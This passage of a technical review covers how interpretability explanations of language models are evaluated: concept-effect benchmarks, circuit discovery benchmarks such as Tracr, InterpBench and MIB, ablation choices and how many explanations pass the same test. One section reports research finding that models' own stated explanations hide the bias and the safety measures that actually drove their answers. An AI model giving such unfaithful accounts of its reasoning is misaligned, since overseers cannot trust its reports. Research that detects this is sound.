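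Much of a matching method's error can also come from a lack of suitable texts to choose from. Gat and colleagues trained their own matcher to recognise good counterfactuals, and its error was 0.52 when it chose from ordinary reviews. When they added the human-written edits to the candidates, the error fell to 0.09.

### Why the references are "silver"

Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" instead of gold. The counterfactuals are exact given the equations, the stored noise and GPT-4o as the writer, but the process and the texts are artificial. The equations simplify patterns in labour statistics and medical studies, and real applicants don't write like GPT-4o with a persona.

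They argue that the artificial equations don't matter for evaluating explanations, which only have to be true to the model. This limited claim is right, because a model has a definite response to any pair of texts, including unrealistic ones, and the benchmark measures that response accurately.

The equations still affect the reference, because they determine which pairs of texts the model is given. GPT-4o, one of the explained models, was not trained on LIBERTy's data, so removing gender from the equation for education would leave the model unchanged. But its reference effect of gender would no longer include any effect that passes through the applicant's degree. A method's rank could then change even though the model and the explanation stayed the same.

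The same issue complicates one of the paper's findings about the models. Toker and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to each concept by adding up the absolute changes in its probabilities, and report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 react less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models do. They think this is probably due to training meant to reduce bias. The results for the CVs mostly fit this pattern, but in the nurse interviews GPT-4o's sensitivity to race is 0.724, the highest of the five models. GPT-4o may be responding to the department where a nurse works rather than to race itself, because race influences the department in LIBERTy's equations, and the department has a large effect on GPT-4o's predictions (1.203). A sensitivity measure based on total effects can't distinguish a biased model from an unbiased one that responds to the department.

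### Comparing a model's stated reasons with its causes

Concept effects can also test the explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of good qualities. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of cases and age in 62%, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations again never mentioned gender.

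They generalise this comparison by giving each concept two numbers. The causal effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers after and before a change to the concept, averaged over the alternative values. For gender in the nursing example it is

0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42 nats.

The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason, averaged over the original and the changed questions. For gender, it is 0. The faithfulness of the explanations for one question is the Pearson correlation between these two numbers across all of that question's concepts.

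Correlation is convenient because a divergence and a percentage have no common unit, but it is lenient. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the explanations cite them 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. The correlation is 1, although half of the explanations cite a concept that had no effect. As with order-faithfulness, explanations score well if they get the relative importance of the concepts right. The individual numbers can be more informative than the score, and Matton and colleagues stress the value of seeing which influential concepts the explanations leave out.

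A second language model lists the concepts in each question, writes the altered versions, and judges which concepts each explanation cites. Its work needs to be checked separately. Because each question contains few concepts and sampling many answers is expensive, Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset. They assume that similar concepts have effects of similar size, so evidence about gender in one question also helps estimate its effect in another.

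The method was tested on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One test used ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups, with added weak evidence that a model could use to excuse a biased choice. GPT-3.5 gave the most faithful explanations. All three models' explanations appeared faithful about the background of the scene, which had little effect on the answers and was seldom cited, but less faithful about the people's identity and behaviour. The method found explanations that concealed social bias, as earlier research had, and others that concealed the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, it found misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer.

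This approach works on questions that weren't generated from known equations, but it has no recorded noise to use. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, so they measure direct effects. LIBERTy's poor results for edited texts concern total effects, so they don't show that Matton and colleagues' edits are wrong. Still, if the second model also makes a candidate sound more confident when changing her gender from female to male, the method will attribute the effect of that confidence to gender. The tested model's explanation could then correctly cite confidence but lose points for not mentioning gender.

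## Known circuits inside transformers

Concept effects describe how a model's output depends on its input, whereas circuit explanations describe what happens in between. Most language models are *transformers*, which alternate between two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Every component reads from a shared running vector, the *residual stream*, and adds its output to it. The model is therefore a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges are the paths from each component's output to the inputs of later ones. Proposing a circuit means claiming that a small part of this graph produces a given behaviour and that the rest doesn't matter for it.

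Indirect object identification (IOI) is a much-studied behaviour in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers have proposed a circuit for it. In a simplified version, one attention head detects that John appears twice, a second passes this to a third, and the third raises the score of every name except John's.

### Activation patching and interchange interventions

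The usual way to test a circuit is to replace the activations of everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. The replacement can be zero, an average value or the activation from another prompt, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that this choice can even reverse the ranking of methods.

Researchers can also use *activation patching*, replacing one component at a time to find out which ones matter. For the IOI prompt, it could work as follows.

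1. Run the model on a second prompt, in which Mary gives John the apple, and store the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but replace one component's activation with the stored one.
3. Measure how far the score of "Mary" falls relative to that of "John".

A large drop means the component carried information that the answer depends on. When the replacement comes from another input, as here, this is called an *interchange intervention*. Its advantage over zeroing activations is that the component only takes values it would actually take on some input.

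Interchange interventions can also test what a component represents. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give an example with two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds the way children do at school, with a variable for the carried one:

carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0

For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we keep 17 + 25 as the base input but take the carry from 30 + 47, the school method gives 32.

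Suppose someone claims that two features inside the model hold the carry. To test this, we run the model on 17 + 25 but give those two features the values they have on 30 + 47, which has no carry. An answer of 32 supports the claim. If the answer is still 42, the features had no effect here. If it is 77, they transferred the whole answer rather than just the carry.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such input pairs for which the model's answer matches the hypothesis. The score depends on which pairs are chosen. Two random additions have the same carry about half the time, in which case the answer shouldn't change, so features with no effect would score about 50%. On pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, where the tens digits match but the carry differs, the same features would score 0, because the answer should change from 92 to 82. Mueller and colleagues mix the two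 types of pair equally, so these features would score roughly 25%.

### Tracr

Passing these tests is evidence for a circuit, but in an ordinary language model nobody can check the result against the true circuit. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) starts with a known mechanism by compiling a human-written program into the weights of a transformer.

The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to a transformer's components. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select operation marks which positions each position should look at, and an aggregate operation averages the values found there, as an attention head can. One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", its two variables are

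is_x = (1, 0, 0, 1)

frac_prevs = (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2)

An elementwise operation produces the first line. The third value in the second line is the average of the first three values of is_x, (1 + 0 + 0)/3.

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps.

1. It turns the program into a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each node can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
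3. It translates each node into an MLP or an attention block, using a library of blocks that the researchers designed by hand.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable and connects the blocks.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled model for this program has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The model has four layers because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, but the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. A researcher therefore knows which component computes each variable, where the result is stored and which components are idle.

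In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and that its features never overlap, whereas trained networks are thought to store many features in the same dimensions. A discovery method could therefore do well on a Tracr model just by detecting which components aren't zero. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream so that variables had to share dimensions, but Gupta and colleagues reply that the idle components are still zero afterwards.

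### How InterpBench trains a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues keep the compiled model as a blueprint and train a new network to follow it. They first match each component of the blueprint to one in the same layer of the new network. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, while the blueprint usually has one or two, so some heads fall outside the circuit. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three errors.

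1. The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes.
2. The interchange loss applies the same interchange intervention to matching components of both models and penalises any difference between their outputs.
3. The strictness loss applies an interchange intervention to a component outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the correct answer.

The first two were already part of an older method, interchange intervention training. The third makes it *strict* interchange intervention training (SIIT). Gupta and colleagues show why it is needed with a blueprint that computes 3x + 2. Suppose the new network adds up three nodes,

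h₁ = 3x + 2, h₂ = 5x, h₃ = −5x

and only h₁ is supposed to be in the circuit. The output is always right, because h₂ and h₃ cancel. Taking h₁ from x = 2 while the base input is x = 1 gives 8 + 5 − 5 = 8, exactly as in the blueprint, so the first two losses are zero. But taking h₂ from x = 2 gives 5 + 10 − 5 = 10 instead of 5. The strictness loss penalises this and pushes h₂ and h₃ towards values that don't depend on x.

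A component can still contribute a constant to the output. If h₁ = 3x and h₂ = 2, the output is still right and no interchange intervention on h₂ changes it, but setting h₂ to zero does. Something like this seems to happen in practice. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit had an effect, but when they replaced them with zeros, some components outside it did too. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, and add that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable. Whether h₂ belongs to the circuit depends on how a circuit is defined, because h₂ contributes to every output but carries no information about the input.

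InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 based on RASP programs and one on the simplified IOI circuit. The researchers trained the 16 main networks until IIA reached 100% on held-out inputs and no intervention on a component outside the circuit changed an answer on those inputs. Networks trained without the strictness loss failed this second check. The SIIT networks' weights are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's are. However, the SIIT networks are still small, and each performs only one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) is among the papers that report doubts about whether results on built models carry over to ordinarily trained ones.

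The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) examined 84 of the program-based networks and kept 35. They excluded one as defective and 48 because their circuits were identical to those of eight others once query, key and value connections (the three inputs of an attention head) were merged. They also applied SIIT to 30 further programs, and 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program on new inputs. SIIT evidently doesn't work for every program, so a benchmark that keeps only the successes may favour programs that are easy to learn.

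### Scoring discovery methods against the true circuits

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits.

- ACDC goes through the edges one at a time, patches each, and discards it if the output hardly changes.
- Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns a mask that preserves the behaviour with as few parts as possible. One version masks nodes and another masks edges.
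- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate what patching each edge would do, which is much faster than patching them all.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs.

Their measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) over edges. It equals the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, so 1 is perfect and a random ranking averages 0.5.

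ACDC did significantly better than node-level SP (p ≈ 0.0004). The effect size was 0.742, meaning a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen SP score about 74% of the time. The original ACDC paper found the two about equally good, but it mostly compared them on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which might be wrong. ACDC also beat edge-level SP and plain EAP. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG wasn't significant.

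Part of this ranking may come from how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, perhaps because training continued until the interchange scores were perfect, and they suggest this as one reason SP and plain EAP did badly. If so, a side effect of SIIT lowered these methods' scores. This also weakens the claim that InterpBench is a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large language models. A method that does badly because of tiny gradients could do better on a network without them.

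### Precision and recall

A method can have a high AUROC without finding the circuit. Suppose a network has 100 edges, six of them in the circuit, and a method ranks six edges from outside the circuit first and the six circuit edges next. Each circuit edge ranks above 88 of the 94 other edges, so the AUROC is 88/94 ≈ 0.94. But if we take the top six edges as the circuit, all six are wrong, so precision (the share of selected edges that are in the circuit) and recall (the share of circuit edges that are selected) are both 0.

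Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on 16 networks, 15 from InterpBench and one of their own, and reported all three measures. For precision and recall, they let each method name at most as many edges as the true circuit has, which is 5.7% of all edges in the median case.

| Method (medians over 16 networks) | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
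| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| SP, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| SP, nodes | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Even the best methods, with an AUROC close to 1, miss about four in ten of the true edges. Plain EAP does much better here than one would expect from Gupta and colleagues' account, and it outperforms both versions of SP. The reason for the reversal is unclear, because the two studies used different selections of networks and may also have used different settings.

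The ranking of the top methods also depends on the choice of cut-offs. For methods that score edges individually, the AUROC values in the table use every possible cut-off, but Tan and colleagues' main evaluation uses circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. In the smallest networks, which have 110 edges, the three lowest sizes are too small to include even one edge. EAP-IG has the highest median with the ten sizes, followed by two new methods. When all cut-offs are used, ACDC ranks first and the new methods fall behind ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP.

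One of the new methods trains a neural network on 25 cases with known circuits, then uses it to predict the circuits of networks it hasn't seen. Its median AUROC was 0.946 with the ten sizes, but its precision was only 0.53 and its recall 0.46. Tan and colleagues present these results as preliminary and don't claim to have the strongest method.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used 16 InterpBench cases to test CircuitLasso, a method that makes no interventions. It records activations on ordinary inputs and fits a sparse linear regression that predicts the activations of later components from those of earlier ones. Yin and colleagues report that it matches EAP and EAP-IG in accuracy while using a fraction of the compute. They say they want to know which components influence which others, not how large each effect is, so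 a correlational method is reasonable.

Their measure is the structural Hamming distance, which counts the edges that would have to change to turn the proposed circuit into the true one. When the true circuit is sparse, methods that select very few edges score well on this measure. In the network with 100 edges, a method that selects no edges has a distance of 6, the same as one that selects all six true edges and six wrong ones.

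These scores all concern which edges belong to the circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also labels what each component does, using the RASP source. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, tests whether a language-model agent can identify a component's general role and describe in words what that component does in the task.

### MIB's circuit track

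Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods on real language models too. Their benchmark, MIB, has one track for circuits and one for causal variables. The main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small (which can do only IOI), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all small or old by current standards.

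Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the circuit track measures how well a proposed circuit C preserves the behaviour of the full model N when interchange interventions replace everything else:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the score of the original prompt's answer minus the score of the other prompt's answer, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for ∅ and 4 for the proposed circuit, then f is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4.

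A circuit can also outperform the full model if it leaves out a component that works against the right answer. The gap might then be 6, making f 1.25. Whether this is good depends on the question, so Mueller and colleagues use two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f across circuits of different sizes, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and 0 is best. An f of 1.25 therefore improves CPR but is an error of 0.25 under CMD. CMD is closer to fidelity, since an account of what the model does should include the components that make it worse.

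Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to follow a given IOI circuit, as in InterpBench, so that they had one case where the correct circuit was known. They scored the methods on this network by AUROC. These are some of the results for IOI.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
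| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with interchange interventions | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Mueller and colleagues name the "inputs" version of EAP-IG as the best method on average for CMD and CPR, but it ranks only joint sixth of ten on the known circuit. They also find that interchange interventions produce better circuits than average activations. This holds for CMD but not for the known circuit, where plain EAP does slightly better with average activations. CMD uses interchange interventions, so it favours methods that search with them, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. However, the known-circuit column covers only one network, so small differences in it may not mean much.

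Exact patching measures the effect of every edge instead of estimating it, and it has the best CMD on GPT-2, but on the known circuit it does worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They could run it on only a few examples, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing several together.

The second problem is redundancy, which also affected but-for causes in the loan example. If two heads send the same information to a later component and either copy is enough, patching one edge at a time has no effect. Tan and colleagues define the interaction of two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. If the joint effect here is 1, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and a method that scores each edge separately misses all of it. Redundancy can explain missed edges but not an AUROC well below 0.5, which means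 that true edges tended to rank below false ones. Another possible cause of the low AUROC is the treatment of signs, since ranking by signed effect puts edges with strong negative effects last.

Tan and colleagues' reruns show more directly that preserving behaviour is different from finding the circuit, because they computed CMD on networks whose circuits are known. The edge version of SP has a mean CMD of 0.047, almost as good as ACDC's 0.043, while plain EAP has 0.168. Yet EAP finds more of the true edges, with a median recall of 0.59 against SP's 0.47. SP is trained to preserve behaviour and can do so using edges outside the true circuit. On GPT-2 or Llama, where only CPR and CMD are available, SP would look like the better method.

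### MIB's causal-variable track

The other track tests how well a method can locate a given variable in a model, such as the carry in addition. Given a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, the method has to find features in the model's activations that behave like a variable in that hypothesis. For most tasks, the score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. To separate these two variables, the prompts in a pair can differ in both. Suppose the base prompt has options A to D and the answer is D, while the second prompt has options P to S and the answer is Q. An intervention that transfers only the second prompt's answer position should make the model answer B, while one that transfers the letter should make it answer Q. Replacing the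 whole activation vector at a given place can't produce both results, so a method has to pick out different parts of it.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the activation space for each variable. Three other methods in the table below start from existing units. One selects individual numbers in the activation vector, often called neurons. Another selects features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The third replaces the whole vector.

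| IIA in %, averaged over layers and prompt types | Position, Llama | Letter, Llama | Carry, Llama | Carry, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 94 | 54 | 31 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 86 | 47 | 33 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 80 | 38 | 32 |
| Whole vector | 46 | 77 | 35 | 29 |

DAS usually does best, as expected, because its training builds features that maximise the score. A responsibility-based method has the same kind of advantage on a benchmark of responsibility. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS's score as an upper target for the other methods. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer, since the same procedure selected both. SAE features generally did no better than neurons, although SAEs were supposed to provide better units for explaining a model. The two were closer on RAVEL, another dataset in the benchmark, which covers the country, continent and language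 of cities.

These scores aren't measured against a known mechanism either, because the hypotheses about multiple choice and addition come from the researchers, and the models may work differently. A high IIA is evidence that the hypothesis is at least roughly right and that the method has found the variable, but a low IIA is ambiguous. On Gemma, for example, no method found the carry variable with better than chance accuracy. Mueller and colleagues say that the model may contain no such variable, or may represent it in a form that these methods can't detect. On a compiled network, a researcher could find out whether the variable exists by checking the program.

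## When several explanations pass the same causal test

An explanation can pass a causal test without being the only one that does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a model small enough to check by hand. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

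A = X

B = X

Y = A OR B

The output always equals the input, and either copy would be enough to produce it.

### Two pathways to one output

A circuit here is a choice of which nodes to keep, with the others set to 0. If we keep only A, then B = 0 and Y = X OR 0 = X, so the circuit {A} reproduces the model perfectly. So does {B}, by the same reasoning, and so does {A, B}, which removes nothing. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0.

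Requiring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but doesn't distinguish {A} from {B}. Swapping the names of the two nodes leaves the model unchanged, so any rule that ignores the names will rate the two circuits equally. The requirement also eliminates the only circuit that includes both of the model's pathways.

Interventions on single nodes resolve the tie. Under do(A = 1), the model outputs 1 whatever the input is. The circuit {B} doesn't contain A, so it still predicts Y = X, which is wrong when X is 0. Under do(A = 0), the model still outputs X because B carries the signal, but {A} predicts 0, which is wrong when X is 1. If X is 1 half the time, the circuits give wrong answers at these rates:

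| Question | Neither node | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(A = 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| do(A = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| do(B = 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| do(B = 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Only {A, B} answers all five questions correctly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises this with a formula for the error of an explanation e:

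L(e) = E[D(the model's answer to q, the answer e gives to q)]

Here q is a question drawn from a chosen distribution, and D measures how far apart two answers are. The task of explaining a model is *identifiable* if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest L. With only the first question in the table, three circuits tie, so the task isn't identifiable, but with all five questions it is. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions as well as the network. As long as some admissible explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations or leave it unchanged, so removing questions can't break a tie.

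### Listing every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in trained networks. It used networks small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit, which rules out the possibility that a search method missed the right one.

Méloux and colleagues tested two ways of explaining a network. One is to start with a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what each neuron in it computes. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that behave like its variables, judged by IIA. Each involves two steps, and none of the four steps had a unique result. The following counts come from one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR.

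| Step | Condition for passing | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit | Correct on all the data with everything else deleted | 85 |
| Interpret the circuit | Every neuron's activations fit a logic gate | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Find an algorithm | IIA of 100% | Both of the two tried |
| Locate its variables | IIA of 100%, with no redundant mappings | 159 for the two algorithms |

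Multiplying the first two rows gives 45,543 explanations. There are so many partly because Méloux and colleagues allow only true and false as values, while a neuron's activation can take any value. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when neither input is true, 0.5 when one is, and 0 when both are. Counting outputs above 0.25 as true makes the neuron compute NAND, which is true unless both inputs are, while a cut-off of 0.75 makes it compute NOR, which is true only if neither input is. In a second XOR network of the same size, one neuron counts as NAND with a cut-off of −0.003 and as NOR with a cut-off of 0.321.

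Other interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. In the same network, the output neuron receives two values, p and q, and two of the interpretations describe it as "NOT p" and "q AND NOT p". These gates disagree only when p and q are both 0, which no input produces given the gates assigned to the earlier neurons. A researcher could try to distinguish them by setting the two incoming neurons directly. Adding an always-inactive neuron to a perfect circuit also produces another perfect circuit, which inflates the count. So 45,543 overstates how many substantially different accounts of this network there are. But the 159 mappings all passed a test based on interchange interventions, so the non-uniqueness isn't just a result of lenient tests.

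As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity.

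Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish that language models have the same problem, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should explain why.

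### How the choice of ablation changes the score

In the two-pathway model, the three-way tie depends on setting removed nodes to 0. If we set them to 1 instead, {A} outputs X OR 1, which is always 1, so it fails whenever X is 0. {B} fails the same way, and only {A, B} passes. Changing the ablation value has the same result here as adding four questions.

Faithfulness scores for real circuits are also sensitive to such choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes an ablation in terms of six choices.

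| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Attention heads and MLPs, or smaller units such as neurons |
| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output |
| Value | Zero, noise, an average or the activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | Every position in the text or only specified ones |
| Direction | Destroy information from the original prompt, or restore it during a run on an altered prompt |
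| Set | The circuit itself or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination.

Miller and colleagues' main example is the original IOI circuit in GPT-2. The score is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, where the logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. The paper that proposed the circuit reported 87% after replacing nodes outside it with average activations at specified positions. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, the median rose well above 100%. The score fell when they used activations from another prompt instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every position. Some combinations gave less than 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

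Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging the differences first gives 2.25/2.5 = 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. The original study averaged the differences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. They also found a few prompts with scores of tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

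Some of these choices have a right answer. For instance, a circuit defined by its edges should be tested by ablating edges. For most of the others, Miller and colleagues see no clearly correct option, because the ablation is part of what defines the task. Zeroing a component's output also destroys information that is the same for every prompt, such as that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with its average preserves this information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

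### A study of seven analytic choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices change the conclusions an analyst would report. The study is a single-author preprint from August 2026 that covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, IOI. The motivation is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file compatible statements.

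Mahale varied the objective for finding circuits, the ablation, the altered prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short description of which layers dominate it and how large it is, such as "early layers, distributed".

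One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings, or *specifications*. In 52.3% of these, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a statement. Only 13 of the 3,960 specifications that used a metric called comprehensiveness dropped out, compared with 78% of those that used one called sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for about half of the remaining specifications instead of the planned quarter.

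Among the circuits that passed the test, 73.2% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next (28.5%) attributed it to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the edges found in either. Holding the evaluation metric constant reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Holding any other choice constant left it above 70%, and the seed made almost no difference.

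Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits contain between 10 and 10,000 of the network's 32,491 edges. A third have 10 edges and 27% have 10,000, so about 18% of all pairs contain one of each. The two circuits in such a pair can share at most 0.1% of their combined edges, even if the large one contains the small one, and they can never produce the same statement.

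When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of matching sizes, so discovery did find something about the model. Without this control, the comparison misleadingly favors random circuits, which disagree 67.7% of the time versus 73.2% for discovered ones, because a large random circuit touches every component and so always produces the same statement.

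Even 27.5% is a lot for a document that a regulator is supposed to rely on. But 73.2% is a poor estimate of how often two analysts would disagree in practice, because the losses are uneven and the circuits vary in size. Analysts would probably not choose at random between circuits of 10 and 10,000 edges. Mahale registered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it.

### Real multiplicity and disagreement over settings

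Méloux and colleagues studied networks in which many circuits pass the same test, so more than one explanation is correct, at least by that test. Mahale's specifications use different tests, so two of them can lead to different explanations even if each test has only one right answer.

Sampling can also make explanations disagree. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes instability caused by a limited set of prompts, which a better estimator can reduce, from instability caused by the method's settings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from about 10,000 and searched for a circuit in each sample. A new method, CEAP, found circuits that were more similar across samples than EAP-IG's and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. Some of the variation in EAP-IG's circuits therefore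 came from the method, not the model. The paper also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits. This doesn't count as multiplicity here either, because the model may handle the templates differently.

One way to separate these cases is to test both circuits on new prompts, each under the settings that produced it and the settings that produced the other. If both circuits pass both tests, the network has at least two circuits for the behaviour. If each passes only its own test, the two settings measure different things. If a circuit fails its own test, it was probably found only because of the prompts originally sampled.

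There is reason to expect that large models also have several genuine circuits for the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The argument is that many different sets of edges add up to nearly the same output, and a small difference doesn't change the prediction if the top answer leads by a margin. Suppose eight attention heads each add 1 point to the score of "Mary", and the model predicts "Mary" if the score is at least 4. Any four heads are then enough, so there are 70 smallest circuits, and each shares no heads with the circuit made of the other four.

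This argument suggests that confident answers should have more alternative circuits, because a larger margin tolerates larger differences. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports the opposite for sets of neurons in real models, where alternatives are common when the model's confidence is low and less common when it is high. The proof may therefore establish that alternatives exist without reliably predicting where they occur. The paper also reports that zeroing neurons gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' activations with ones from other inputs, so the choice of ablation remains a problem even when studying real multiplicity.

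Having several explanations pass the same test might also be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If Mahale's circuits were like this, the analysts would be describing different parts of one mechanism.

Mahale compares pairs of circuits using *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance. The circuits in a pair were right about equally often, and both were right or both wrong on 60% of examples. But their kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed barely more than expected by chance.

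This shows that many of the circuits aren't interchangeable, but partly because those circuits don't work. The smallest ones were right on only about 51% of examples, close to chance for a choice between two names. They may have passed the causal test because comprehensiveness generally measures how much removing a part harms the behaviour, and ten edges can be necessary without being sufficient. The largest circuits were right on 95% of examples and gave the same answer on 92%. Their kappa depends on a few errors, so it is weaker evidence that they work differently. Mahale's study therefore supports the claim that different settings produce different conclusions more strongly than the claim that GPT-2 contains many complete mechanisms for this task.

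### Replies to non-uniqueness

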